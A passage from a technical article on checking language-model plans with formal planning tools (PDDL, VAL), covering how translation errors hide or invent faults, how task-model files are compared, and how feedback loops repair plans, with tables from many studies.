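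Most of these figures are well above the 5% bound for written plans, but they are not directly comparable because the agents did not know where everything was and the counts include failed attempts. The counts also combine unsupported and removable steps. In ALFWorld, failed retries made up 20% of all actions under the earlier method, more than half of its redundant actions. In a formal plan, these retries would mostly be unsupported steps. LAMB had no failed retries, and most of its remaining redundant actions were looking again at things the agent had already seen.

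### Domain, length and names

The same models can do well in one domain and badly in another. The table shows Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' offline results by domain, averaged over models and prompting strategies. The last column gives the best result from any single combination of model and prompting strategy on the domain's eight solvable tasks.

| Domain | Steps in shortest plan | Executable plans | Valid plans | Best combination |
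|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoadBalancing | 3–8 | 67% | 56% | 7 of 8 |
| Gripper | 5–29 | 48% | 46% | 8 of 8 |
| Logistics | 9–63 | 41% | 30% | 8 of 8 |
| Blocksworld | 4–14 | 33% | 30% | 5 of 8 |
| Hospital | 2–11 | 28% | 28% | 4 of 8 |

The type of failure also varies by domain. In Hospital, nearly every plan that could run also reached the goal, so unsupported steps account for almost all the failures. Moving or discharging a patient leaves a dirty bed, which the plan has to take into account later. In Logistics, about a quarter of the executable plans missed the goal. Frontier models' results also vary by domain. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, where LAMA solved 34.

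Longer plans have more chances to fail, but errors aren't independent, so length alone doesn't determine how often plans contain unsupported steps. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being supported, a 63-step plan would have a 53% chance of containing no unsupported steps, and a 200-step plan only a 13% chance. Armony and colleagues found that the quality of o4-mini's plans declined as tasks became more complex. However, a single combination of model and prompt solved all eight Logistics tasks, including the one that needs 63 steps, while no combination solved a Hospital task that needs only six. Long Logistics and Gripper plans repeat a simple pattern, so a model that gets the pattern right once can get it right many times.

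The names used in a planning task affect how often a model's plans are valid, even though they don't change the task's logic. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, starting with the original names and replacing more of the fact and action names with meaningless ones each time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, and the additional failures came from malformed and unsupported steps. With only 40 tasks, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

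Newer models depend less on familiar names, as the small drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro shows. The model's reasoning shows that it recognised a well-known puzzle behind the random strings in four of the eight domains. It lost only seven tasks in total across the other four, so this recognition probably does not fully explain the small drop.

The effect also depends on how the model receives the task. Armony and colleagues tested o4-mini with random names in several formats.

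| Prompt | Blocksworld, original names | Blocksworld, random names | Logistics, original names | Logistics, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL with an example | 99% | 99% | 91% | 89% |
| Prose with an example | 94% | 71% | 89% | 16% |
| Prose without an example | 94% | 74% | 45% | 12% |

Random names made almost no difference when the prompts were in PDDL, but they sharply reduced the number of valid plans when the prompts were in prose. Most people describe their tasks in prose, often with names that mean something only within their organisation, so a fault rate measured with PDDL prompts is likely to be too low for them.

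## How translation errors hide faults or invent them

Most of the fault rates above come from checks against task models that people wrote. When a language model writes the task model, or translates the written plan into a formal one, VAL may correctly check a task or plan that differs from the intended one. Some translation errors show up in the search for removable steps, others make VAL reject a sound plan, and a few show up in neither test.

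### One translation error at a time

With a correct translation, VAL accepts the robot's seven-step plan, and the removable steps are the trip to the archive (steps 1 and 2) and the photograph (step 5). The table shows how single translation errors change these results. Its entries are deduced from the definitions of a valid plan and a removable step, not taken from experiments.

| Translation error | VAL | Steps that look removable | What can go wrong |
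|---|---|---|---|
| `move` loses the precondition `(open ?to)` | Passes | 1, 2, 3, 5 | A plan that never unlocks the office passes |
| The initial state lists the office as open | Passes | 1, 2, 3, 5 | The same |
| The user also wanted the photograph, but the goal omits it | Passes | 1, 2, 5 | A plan without the photograph passes |
| `move` no longer removes the robot from the room it leaves | Passes | 1, 2, 5 | A plan that never returns from the archive passes |
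| `move` gains the precondition `(hand-free)` | Fails at step 6 | Undefined | Every delivery plan fails |
| `unlock` adds `(unlocked office)`, but `move` needs `(open office)` | Fails at step 6 | Undefined | Every delivery plan fails |
| The goal gains `(photographed lab)` | Passes | 1, 2 | The good four-step plan fails |
| The translator drops the photograph from the formal plan | Passes | 1, 2 | Nobody examines the photograph |
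| The translator adds an unlocking step that the written plan lacked | Passes | 1, 2, 5 | The written plan leaves the robot at a locked door |

Suppose the translation omits `move`'s requirement that the destination be open. VAL still passes the robot's plan, correctly, because the plan unlocks the office. In the support analysis, however, the unlocking step now looks unnecessary. A reviewer who knows about the lock will conclude that the task model is wrong, so the analysis has exposed an error that VAL missed. But a program that automatically deletes removable steps will turn a working plan into one that fails at the office door, and VAL will pass that plan too.

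Whether this warning appears depends on the plan. VAL passes a plan that unlocks the office too late, after the robot has supposedly walked in, and the analysis again flags the unlocking. VAL also passes a plan that never unlocks the office, but that plan has no unlocking step to flag. The analysis therefore flags a plan that works but misses the most obvious plan that fails. To find lost preconditions, it helps to also analyse a plan that is known to work in reality, if there is one.

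Wrongly listing the office as open at the start has the same effect on this task as omitting the open-room requirement from `move`, but the backward test, which follows causal links from the goal, gives different results for the two errors. If `move` lacks the requirement, no other step uses anything the unlocking step supplies. The unlocking step keeps its causal link if the office is listed as open, because it is still the nearest supplier of `(open office)`.

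A lost goal also makes the steps that served it look removable. If the problem file kept a request for the photograph but lost the delivery, six of the seven steps would look removable. A lost deletion is subtler. The two halves of the trip to the archive are normally removable only together, but if leaving the lab doesn't delete the fact that the robot is there, the return step becomes removable by itself.

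An invented precondition usually makes the validator reject the plan. If moving requires a free hand, VAL stops at step 6 and its repair advice is to free the hand, so there is no valid plan in which to search for removable steps. A planner would report that the task has no solution, since the robot can't carry anything anywhere. Anyone who knows that the delivery is possible can then infer that the task model is wrong. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a related error, in which a language model gives one fact two names, such as `tile-clear` and `tile-free`. The robot's task model would have the same error if unlocking produced `(unlocked office)` and moving required `(open office)`.

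However, an invented precondition doesn't cause a rejection if the plan happens to satisfy it. If the translation wrongly required a photograph of the lab before dropping a sample, VAL would pass the robot's plan and the photograph would look necessary. An invented goal of photographing the lab has the same result. Both tests also miss steps that the translator dropped or added. Keeping each written step next to its formal action would reveal these changes, but finding the invented goal requires comparing the goal with the user's request.

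### Loose ends in the task model

None of the experiments described below deliberately damages a task model and then searches a plan for removable steps, so they do not show how often the warning about a lost precondition appears in practice. *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues, 2024) has the closest test, which checks generated files for signs of an error. One check flags initial facts that no action requires, another flags goal facts that no action produces, and a third runs a planner and reports the actions that the resulting plan does not use.

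These checks would catch the robot's missing precondition even if the plan under review never unlocks the office. Without `(open ?to)`, no action requires an open room, so the first check flags `(open lab)` and `(open archive)`. The planner's own plan would only grab the sample, move, and drop it, so the third check reports `unlock` as unused. If the only error is that the initial state lists the office as open, the first check finds nothing, but the third still reports `unlock`.

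Smirnov and colleagues had GPT-4 write both files for five tasks, five times each. The plans used all the generated actions in the simplest task, carrying objects with a gripper. They used 82% in a household task, about half in logistics and pizza-making, and 33% in changing a tyre, where four of the five runs produced no plan. Smirnov and colleagues attribute the unused actions to GPT-4's tendency to omit important dependencies between actions. Unused actions were suspicious here because GPT-4 had chosen the actions for one particular goal. A domain file normally serves many tasks, so a plan for one of them may not need every action.

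The correction step can also remove the warning without fixing the error. When an initial fact is unused, the system suggests either deleting it or adding it to an action's precondition. Deleting `(open lab)` and `(open archive)` would clear the warnings but still let the robot walk through locked doors. Smirnov and colleagues accept that their checks cannot guarantee a correct model.

### Files that pass every check

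A planner can solve a generated file that describes the wrong task. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested this on problem files in *Planetarium*, with the domain file supplied. A parser accepted 96.1% of GPT-4o's files and a planner solved 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. The figures are now out of date, but the method for judging the files remains useful.

The method has to recognise that different files can describe the same task. Suppose one version of the robot's goal is `(item-at sample office)` and another adds `(hand-free)`. The sample is the only thing the robot can hold, so its hand is free whenever the sample is in the office, and the two goals are equivalent. Zuo and colleagues compare files as follows:

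1. Turn the initial state and the goal of each file into graphs that connect facts to objects.
2. Add to each goal every fact that must be true in all reachable states where the goal holds.
3. Look for a way of renaming the objects that makes the two files' graphs identical.

They proved this procedure correct, but it requires both files to share a domain file. They also had to work out a separate efficient version of the second stage for each of their three domains.

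Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, applied stricter checks to generated problem files. Each file had to parse and use the domain's vocabulary correctly. A planner had to find a plan that VAL accepted. Finally, another language-model call, the critic, had to judge the file faithful to the description. The language model could try to repair a rejected file up to twice. Rosa and colleagues then compared each final file with the benchmark's reference file, ignoring object names and the order of facts. The table shows the share of all problems for which the file passed every check but did not match the reference.

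| Problems | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, Gripper and Floortile, which have an equivalence test | 12–30% | 0–19% | 0–23% |
| Depot, Logistics and Satellite | 2–3% | 2–33% | 32–33% |
| Six domains with time or numbers | 50–67% | 83–92% | 68–78% |

Each range covers prompts with and without a worked example, and the first row also covers tasks from two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have some of the highest shares because nearly all their files passed the checks, so almost every mismatch counts toward the share.

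The equivalence test shows that these figures should be read differently for each model. On the *Planetarium* tasks, without an example, 23% of Opus 4.7's files passed the checks but did not match the reference. All its files were equivalent to the reference, however, so none of the mismatches was an error by that test. In the same setting, four of GPT-5.5's 59 files passed every check but described a different task.

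For GPT-4.1 mini, most mismatches in the first row were real differences. Every file that matches the reference is also equivalent to it, so the harmless variations are the files that are equivalent but don't match. In the setting with 30% accepted mismatches, 20% of all files matched and 26.7% were equivalent, so at most 6.7 percentage points of the 30% can be harmless variations. In the other three settings, the two rates were identical, so none of the mismatches were harmless.

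No equivalence test exists for the domains with time or numbers, and the comparison there is especially strict because it covers starting quantities and the objective, such as minimising fuel use. One accepted file required a Mars rover to collect and report a soil sample but omitted the request to recharge as rarely as possible. Such an omission matters a great deal when a planner has to choose the best plan. It matters less when VAL checks an existing plan, because a missing objective does not affect whether the plan is valid, although a wrong starting quantity does. Rosa and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of error in their match rates, so the share of accepted files that would cause VAL to give a wrong result is probably lower than the table suggests, by an unknown amount.

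They also checked the critic by hand on 24 of GPT-4.1 mini's files, judging each by its faithfulness to the description.

| Critic's verdict | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9 | 3 |
| Reject | 8 | 4 |

The critic matched the human judgment in 13 cases, while accepting every file would have matched it in 17. In one false rejection, its stated reason was that a crate could not be clear while standing on another crate, although "clear" means only that nothing is on top of it. The sample is small, and the researchers picked it to cover different kinds of output, so it does not give general error rates. The critic was GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

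Stricter checks can also cause false rejections. On tasks from AutoPlanBench, the second benchmark, the pipeline rejected between 16% and 19% of GPT-4.1 mini's files even though they matched the reference. The repairs also did some damage in Depot, Logistics and Satellite. Without a worked example, the share of matching files fell from 67% before repair to 57% after.

### Judging plans directly or through a formal model

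Instead of writing a formal model for a checker, a language model could read the plan and judge it directly. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on plans from PlanBench, a public benchmark. In the formal approach, the language model translated the situation, the actions and the plan into the language of NuSMV, a model checker, and wrote the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached the goal. When NuSMV could not process the translation, the researchers recorded the case as undecided and left it out of the accuracy figure. The last column of the table counts these cases as errors.

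| Model | Correct, judging directly | Correct, through the formal model | Undecided | Correct, counting undecided as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 6.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 52.1% | 34.6% | 34.0% |

For both models, adding an exact checker made the verdicts worse, because the translation introduced more errors than the checker removed. GPT-5's errors were mostly false rejections. Of the plans that passed the check against the formal model, 99.4% were valid, but about one valid plan in 15 failed it. This may be because, as in the robot example, a missing initial fact or effect makes the checker reject every valid plan that relies on it, whereas a missing precondition hides a fault only in plans that violate that precondition.

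The comparison is limited because the formal language was not PDDL, GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, and the prompt contained only one example translation. PlanBench has also been public for years, so GPT-5 may have seen similar tasks in training, which could have helped its direct judgments. Ramani and colleagues also found cases where a formal model passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent, so a verdict can be correct even when the translation is wrong. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a verdict is more reliable because it came from a formal tool. The comparison could come out differently with a task model that people have written and tested.

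### Which parts of a task get lost

*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found with scheduling tasks that counting actions is a poor way to check a translation. Each task had between 5 and 100 actions with different durations. All the actions were compulsory, and some had to wait for others. Four language models translated the task descriptions into PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that includes durations.

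| Part of the task | Preserved in PDDL 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Number of actions | 99.1% |
| Durations | 24.2% |
| Dependencies between actions | 10.4% |
| Goals | 1.1% |

PDDL has no direct way to write "step 2 must finish before step 4 starts". The language model has to invent a fact such as "step 2 is done", make step 2 produce it and make step 4 require it. To make step 4 compulsory, it also has to add "step 4 is done" to the goal. If any part of this is missing, the planner may still find a plan, but the plan can leave out actions the task requires.

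VAL would pass such a plan, as well as a complete plan with its steps in the wrong order if the dependencies were missing from the file. The search for removable steps would do better here. No step in these tasks is really removable, but with nearly all the goals missing, the search would flag most of a correct plan.

The 10.4% figure may overstate the loss somewhat, because the resulting schedules had the right total duration in 45% of cases, and a schedule built without most of the dependencies would usually be too short. Perhaps the files expressed some dependencies in a form that the measurement did not count.

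The models had mostly understood the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues asked them only to list the actions, durations and dependencies, and had an ordinary program write the PDDL from the list, the share of correct plans rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. With a perfect list, the share was 83.9%, so most of the remaining failures came from the conversion to PDDL or from the planner. The same lists gave better results with a constraint solver, a program for problems such as scheduling. Its input expresses each dependency as a single statement about two start times. When the models wrote directly for this solver, they preserved all the goals and more than 99% of the dependencies.

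In household tasks, goals survive translation much better and preconditions are the bigger problem. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TESS*, built an agent in which a language model translates each instruction into goal facts and writes the preconditions and effects of every action as short Python functions. A search program then looks for a plan. On 1,000 tasks, 96% of the goal translations were correct. Xu and colleagues sorted the 40 errors into three kinds:

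- Some goals contained a harmless extra fact. For "go to the dishwasher and close it", the translation also required the agent to end up near the dishwasher, where it would be anyway.
- Others contained an extra fact that contradicted the rest. "Grab both objects and make sure they are inside the cupboard" became a goal in which the agent holds the objects while they are in the cupboard, which no plan can achieve.
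- In a third group, the model chose the wrong kind of fact. When a bag had to "sit on" a shoe rack, it used the fact for a person sitting on something.

VAL would reject every plan for the contradictory goal, so that error would be easy to notice. The extra fact would have no effect in the dishwasher task, but in another task it could make a pointless walk look necessary.

The actions the language model generated had omissions like the robot's missing lock. They did not require an appliance to be plugged in before it is switched on, a dishwasher to be stopped before it is opened, or an agent to have a free hand before handling another object. A validator using these actions would accept a plan that switches on an unplugged radio. If a plan did include plugging in the radio, that step would look unnecessary.

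Supplying the correct goals raised the agent's success rate from 80% to 82%. Supplying the correct actions as well raised it to 92.5%, and a longer search solved the remaining tasks. Errors in the action descriptions therefore lowered the success rate about five times as much as errors in the goals, although this ratio comes from a single system with fairly simple goals.

The initial state can also be wrong when nobody can observe everything. In *UniDomain* (2025), a planning system for robots, misidentified or misplaced objects led to a wrong initial state in 53% of the failures during planning. Misread goals accounted for 13%. A language model may also record a fact as true when it is only likely. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models to fill in missing facts about a building from statistics such as "86% of the time, room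 2 is directly east of room 1". The models treated these statistics almost as certainties when they wrote the PDDL. Ordinary PDDL has no way to express "probably", so the uncertainty is lost. If a robot is told that the office is usually open in the mornings, a translator could write this as `(open office)`, and VAL would then pass a plan that never unlocks the door.

### When one model writes both the plan and the task model

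Validation works best when any errors in the plan and the task model are unrelated. If a language model overlooks that a room is locked when it reads the task description, it may write a plan without the unlocking step and also a `move` action that doesn't require the room to be open. VAL then passes the plan because it satisfies the faulty task model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model omits the unlocking step from 10% of its plans and the open-room requirement from 10% of its task models. If the two errors are unrelated, they coincide in 1% of cases, and VAL catches nine out of ten faulty plans. If a single misreading causes both, they coincide in 10% of cases, and VAL catches none. Measuring the two error rates separately would not reveal the problem, because both are 10% in either scenario.

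The experiment by Ramani and colleagues does not test the case where the same model writes and translates a plan, because its plans came from the benchmark. The extreme case is a plan derived from the generated files themselves, as in Huang and Zhang's experiment, which always passes a check against those files.

Using a different language model to write the task model should reduce the overlap, but it can't eliminate it. If the description omits that the office is locked, both language models have to fill in that detail, and they may fill it in the same way.

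### Ways to find translation errors

A program can test a translation by comparing it with a reference model. The equivalence test in *Planetarium* does this for problem files in three domains. For domain files, Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, built a tool that determines whether two files can solve the same problems for any set of objects. They proved that the method always gives the right answer, and it took less than 43 seconds on every domain they tried. But anyone who has a correct task model can use it to check the plan itself, so equivalence tests are mainly useful for measuring a translator's reliability before using it on tasks that have no reference.

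A simpler test runs plans in both directions. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024) proposed it, and *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) still uses it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, apply a similar pair of tests to tasks for drones. The robot's task shows what each direction can find:

- *Reference plans in the generated model.* If the generated `move` action wrongly requires a free hand, the correct four-step plan fails there. This direction finds invented requirements.
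- *Generated plans in the reference model.* If the generated `move` action has lost the open-room requirement, a planner using it produces a three-step plan without the unlocking. That plan fails in the reference model, so this direction finds lost requirements.

A failure in either direction proves that the models differ, but passing both does not prove that they are the same. If every room in the test problems is open, for example, the lost requirement never matters and both directions pass. Jiang and colleagues use a looser measure. They solve the generated and the reference problem, then compare the lengths and actions of the two plans. This would also detect the robot's missing step.

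Rosa and colleagues recommend such plan-transfer tests as a next step for evaluating problem files. The same idea could work without a reference if two different language models independently wrote task models and the plans from each task model were run in the other. The two versions may use different names, so someone would first have to match them. If a plan passes in one version and fails in the other, at least one version is wrong, and the failing step shows where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both versions may have left out the same unstated requirement.

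Translating the PDDL back into ordinary language lets people check it without learning the notation, as VeriPlan's users did with their rules. If a language model does the back-translation, it may restore a missing requirement from common sense, and the reader then approves a sentence that the file does not support. Fixed templates, which Jiang and colleagues used to turn problem files into English for their benchmark, avoid this. Even with templates, omissions are hard to spot. A reader might accept "The robot can move from one room to another" without noticing that the condition about the lock is missing.

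Showing the reviewer what the task model allows may therefore work better than describing its contents. The planner's shortest plan is a good place to start. For the damaged robot model, it is "grab the sample, move to the office, drop the sample", and a person who knows the building will see that this cannot work. Another option is to delete a step that seems necessary and run VAL on the rest. If the plan still passes, either the step was unnecessary or the task model is missing the condition that makes it necessary.

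Human review can be quick. Smirnov and colleagues found that correcting a sample of their generated files took a few minutes, compared with hours to write such files from scratch. Review is most useful for the goal, the initial facts that nobody has observed, and any step that looks removable but seems sensible. If a language model wrote the domain file, such a step could plausibly look idle only because the file is missing a precondition, so a person should check what the step was for before anyone deletes it.

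## Sending the findings back to the model

The usual response to a faulty plan is to tell the language model what is wrong and ask for a new one. Kambhampati and colleagues organise this exchange as a loop, the LLM-Modulo framework:

1. The language model receives the task and proposes a plan.
2. A reformatter, often another language-model call, translates the plan into the form each critic needs, such as PDDL actions for VAL.
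3. *Hard critics* test whether the plan is correct. VAL can do this for a PDDL task, and other programs can check a timetable or a budget.
4. *Soft critics* judge style and preference, such as whether people would find the plan easy to follow. These critics may be language models.
5. A controller merges the criticism into one new prompt, and the language model tries again.
6. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the budget of attempts runs out.

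People correct the task model once per domain and clarify the request once per task. Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the repeated prompting, partly because someone who knows the answer can unwittingly steer the language model towards it.

### What acceptance guarantees

Every plan the loop returns has passed all the hard critics, but the loop may return nothing if the language model never proposes an acceptable plan. The guarantee covers only the properties the critics test, and only relative to the task model. The loop can therefore return a plan that fails in reality if the task model omits a precondition, or reject sound plans until its budget runs out if the task model includes a precondition that doesn't exist.

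Repeated attempts also give weak critics more chances to pass a faulty plan. Suppose a language model never finds a sound plan for a task, and the critics pass 5% of its faulty plans. If the attempts are independent, the loop has a 54% chance of accepting a faulty plan within 15 rounds.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop on four kinds of travel and scheduling task, with up to ten rounds. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

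| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full travel itinerary | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Route through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a free time in calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own checking code, so the gains mostly measure how often a model found a plan that this code accepts. They are not evidence that the code checks everything a traveller cares about. In the meeting task, for example, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only for conflicts of time and place, so a schedule with a single meeting could pass.

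*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier travel study, tested different sets of critics. With all the critics, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 5% with all the critics, 2.8% with only the common-sense ones (such as whether the restaurants vary), and 1.6% with only the hard constraints. The differences between the GPT-3.5-Turbo results are uncertain because, on 180 requests, these rates represent only nine, five and three itineraries. Such differences are to be expected, though, because a loop with fewer critics can stop at an itinerary that breaks an unchecked rule.

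### How much to tell the language model

A critic can reject a plan without explanation, name the first error, or list every error. Early experiments used specific error messages. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) selected 50 tasks from each of three domains that GPT-4 had failed, and sent it VAL's findings for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld tasks (82%), 35 of the Logistics tasks (70%), and five of the tasks (10%) in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic as Blocksworld but misleading names. Successful repairs took an average of between three and four rounds in the first two domains and seven in the third.

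These percentages cover only tasks that GPT-4 had failed at first. It had already solved about 34% of the Blocksworld tasks, so if the 50 failures were typical, the loop would have solved about 88% overall. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) also reports about 88% for 100 newly generated Blocksworld tasks, compared with 55% when GPT-4 criticised its own plans.

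Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had less success with a similar loop in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. GPT-4 wrote the domain files, and people with PDDL expertise found 59 errors in them, which GPT-4 then corrected. VAL checked GPT-4's plans against the corrected files and reported unmet preconditions or goals. GPT-4 translated these reports into ordinary language and could receive up to eight per task while planning.

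| Method | Household tasks solved | Logistics tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with VAL's findings | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward with the same domain files | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 often repeated a plan that VAL had just rejected, and some of its corrections introduced new errors. It is hard to justify asking a language model to keep guessing when a classical planner can solve the task, as it can here. Kambhampati and colleagues concede this but argue that the loop also suits tasks that a planner's language cannot fully express.

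None of these experiments shows whether the error messages helped, because GPT-4 also got more attempts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the two effects. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each kind and up to 15 rounds of feedback from a reliable checker. As a control, they repeated the original question without feedback until the checker accepted an answer.

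| Feedback | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 40% | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| Bare rejection | 60% | 10% | 38% | 36% |
| First error | 87% | 8% | 37% | 38% |
| All errors | 83% | 6% | 34% | not tested |
| None, up to 15 attempts | 68% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| None, up to 25 attempts | 72% | 14% | 44% | 42% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a reliable checker. Three of the four columns support this conclusion, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error solved 27 more tasks than a bare rejection and 15 more than 25 fresh attempts, which is too much to attribute to chance. Perhaps GPT-4 could use the message only when the names made sense. In Mystery Blocksworld, the equivalent message might be that an action called "succumb"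 requires a fact called "pain".

Listing every error worked no better than naming only the first in any of these tests. Gundawar and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o-mini on the calendar tasks, where rejecting a plan without naming any error did consistently worse than either. The models are old, but reporting only the first error is a reasonable default, especially since later errors may only be consequences of it.

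A more informative message would name the type of fault, which VAL's advice leaves open. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, add a critic that uses causal links to distinguish three faults:

- *Missing support*: nothing supplies the required fact, as when the plan never unlocks the office.
- *Incorrect ordering*: the supplier comes too late, as when the robot unlocks the office after trying to enter.
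- *Threatened support*: another step removes the fact before anything uses it, as when the robot leaves for the archive and doesn't return before grabbing the sample.

In the third case, the critic would identify the trip to the archive as the cause, so the language model could delete the trip instead of adding a way back.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make local revisions to plans in response to these messages. On 480 tasks, the success rate rose from 81.7% to 90.8% over three rounds. Models trained to rewrite the whole plan gained more in the first round but then stalled, ending 6.7 to 7.3 percentage points above the starting rate, compared with 9.2 for local revisions. The experiments did not compare the critic's messages with VAL's ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributes.

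Sometimes the finding should go back to whoever wrote the task model rather than whoever wrote the plan. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, when a valid reference plan fails on a generated domain file, the language model receives VAL's error and rewrites the domain.

### Repairing the plan without asking

A program can work out how to correct many errors from the errors themselves. If the robot is too far away to grasp an object, the program can insert a step that moves it closer. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for household robots that makes such repairs itself. It simulates the plan, stops at the first violation, applies any correction that follows from the action rules, and starts again. For example, it can insert steps to open a closed cupboard before the robot reaches inside and close it afterwards. The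 system returns the error to the language model only when no such repair exists, and the model gets at most five attempts.

The table gives results on 100 tasks that needed about 12 steps each, with two small open models.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: solved | Qwen3-4B: attempts | Qwen3-8B: solved | Qwen3-8B: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 21.8% | 1 | 41.2% | 1 |
| Errors sent to the model | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
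| Automatic repair only | 67.7% | 1 | 76.2% | 1 |
| Automatic repair, then errors sent to the model | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

For the weaker model, a program that did not query the model again did better than repeatedly sending it error messages, and combining the two methods did better than either alone. Stronger models still benefited from GAVEL. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.6% alone and 99.2% with GAVEL, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 38.6% and 99.4%. Wang and colleagues did not test these two models with error messages alone, which might have produced much of the same gain.

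The simulated world in these tests follows the same action rules as the repair program, so the results do not show what happens when the rules are wrong. If the rules wrongly require a robot to have a free hand for its `move` action, such a program might insert a step that drops the sample before every move.

A validator can intervene even earlier, while the model is still writing. Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues built one into PlanGPT, a small model trained only to plan, in *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation*. PlanGPT develops ten candidate plans at once, and the validator discards any candidate as soon as it contains an unsupported step. In Logistics, the share of solved tasks rose from 63.7% to 79.5%, and no finished plan contained an unsupported step. However, the number of plans that ran to the end without reaching the goal increased from 1,126 to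 1,360. The validator presumably steered some candidates that would have failed midway into steps that were possible but didn't reach the goal.

### Whether repair adds needless steps

Adding whatever the next step lacks can keep a bad idea in the plan, such as the robot's detour to the archive. An experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues indicates how much longer repaired plans can be. They gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a classical planner that starts from an existing plan and fixes its flaws until it is valid. For comparison, they also ran LPG from an empty plan and from a random plan as long as GPT-4's.

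| Starting plan | Blocksworld: search steps | Blocksworld: final length | Logistics: search steps | Logistics: final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 15.8 | 8.5 | 77.5 | 23.7 |
| Random | 20.1 | 9.6 | 144.4 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4's | 8.9 | 10.8 | 51.3 | 32.2 |

Starting from GPT-4's plans saved LPG a good deal of searching, but the final plans were 27% longer in Blocksworld and 36% longer in Logistics than the plans LPG built from scratch. LPG may have added unnecessary steps, or it may have kept unnecessary steps from GPT-4's plans because they didn't make the plan invalid. The averages don't show where the extra steps came from or how many could have been removed.

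The experiment also concerns repairs made by a planner, not a language model. The results of the loop experiments above do not include the number of removable steps in the repaired plans. This would be easy to measure by running action elimination on every accepted plan and comparing those accepted on the first attempt with those that needed several rounds, on tasks of similar difficulty.

### Where a critic for removable steps would fit

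None of the loops above includes a critic that looks for removable steps in valid plans. Kambhampati and colleagues mention translating a plan into a "causal link view" for critics, but do not describe this kind of critic. Liu and colleagues' critic works with causal links, but it has no category for unneeded steps, and the loop ends as soon as VAL accepts the plan.

Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, come close with HALO, a system that chooses among 21 repair and support routines. One routine, adapted from the work of Armony and colleagues, removes duplicate steps and steps that change nothing. Another removes every step after the goal is reached. But both run only after validation fails, so HALO would never examine the photograph in the robot's valid plan. Cutting the end of a plan can also remove a precaution. If the robot delivers the sample and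 then tries to lock the office without meeting a requirement for locking it, the routine cuts the locking step, the shortened plan passes, and the office stays unlocked.

*VerifyLLM* (2025) checks whether each action is necessary and removes redundant ones, but it uses a language model for this check rather than a symbolic test.

A symbolic critic for removable steps would have to come after VAL and could work like this:

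1. When VAL accepts a plan, save it.
2. Run action elimination and list each group of steps that can go together.
3. Either delete the groups or ask the language model about them.
4. Run VAL on any revised plan. If the revision fails, return to the saved plan.

The saved copy matters because a language model that fixes one thing may break another, as Guan and colleagues saw. The critic should normally be soft, since a removable step doesn't make the plan incorrect. A hard critic could block a sensible precaution until the budget ran out.

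### Deleting a removable step or asking about it

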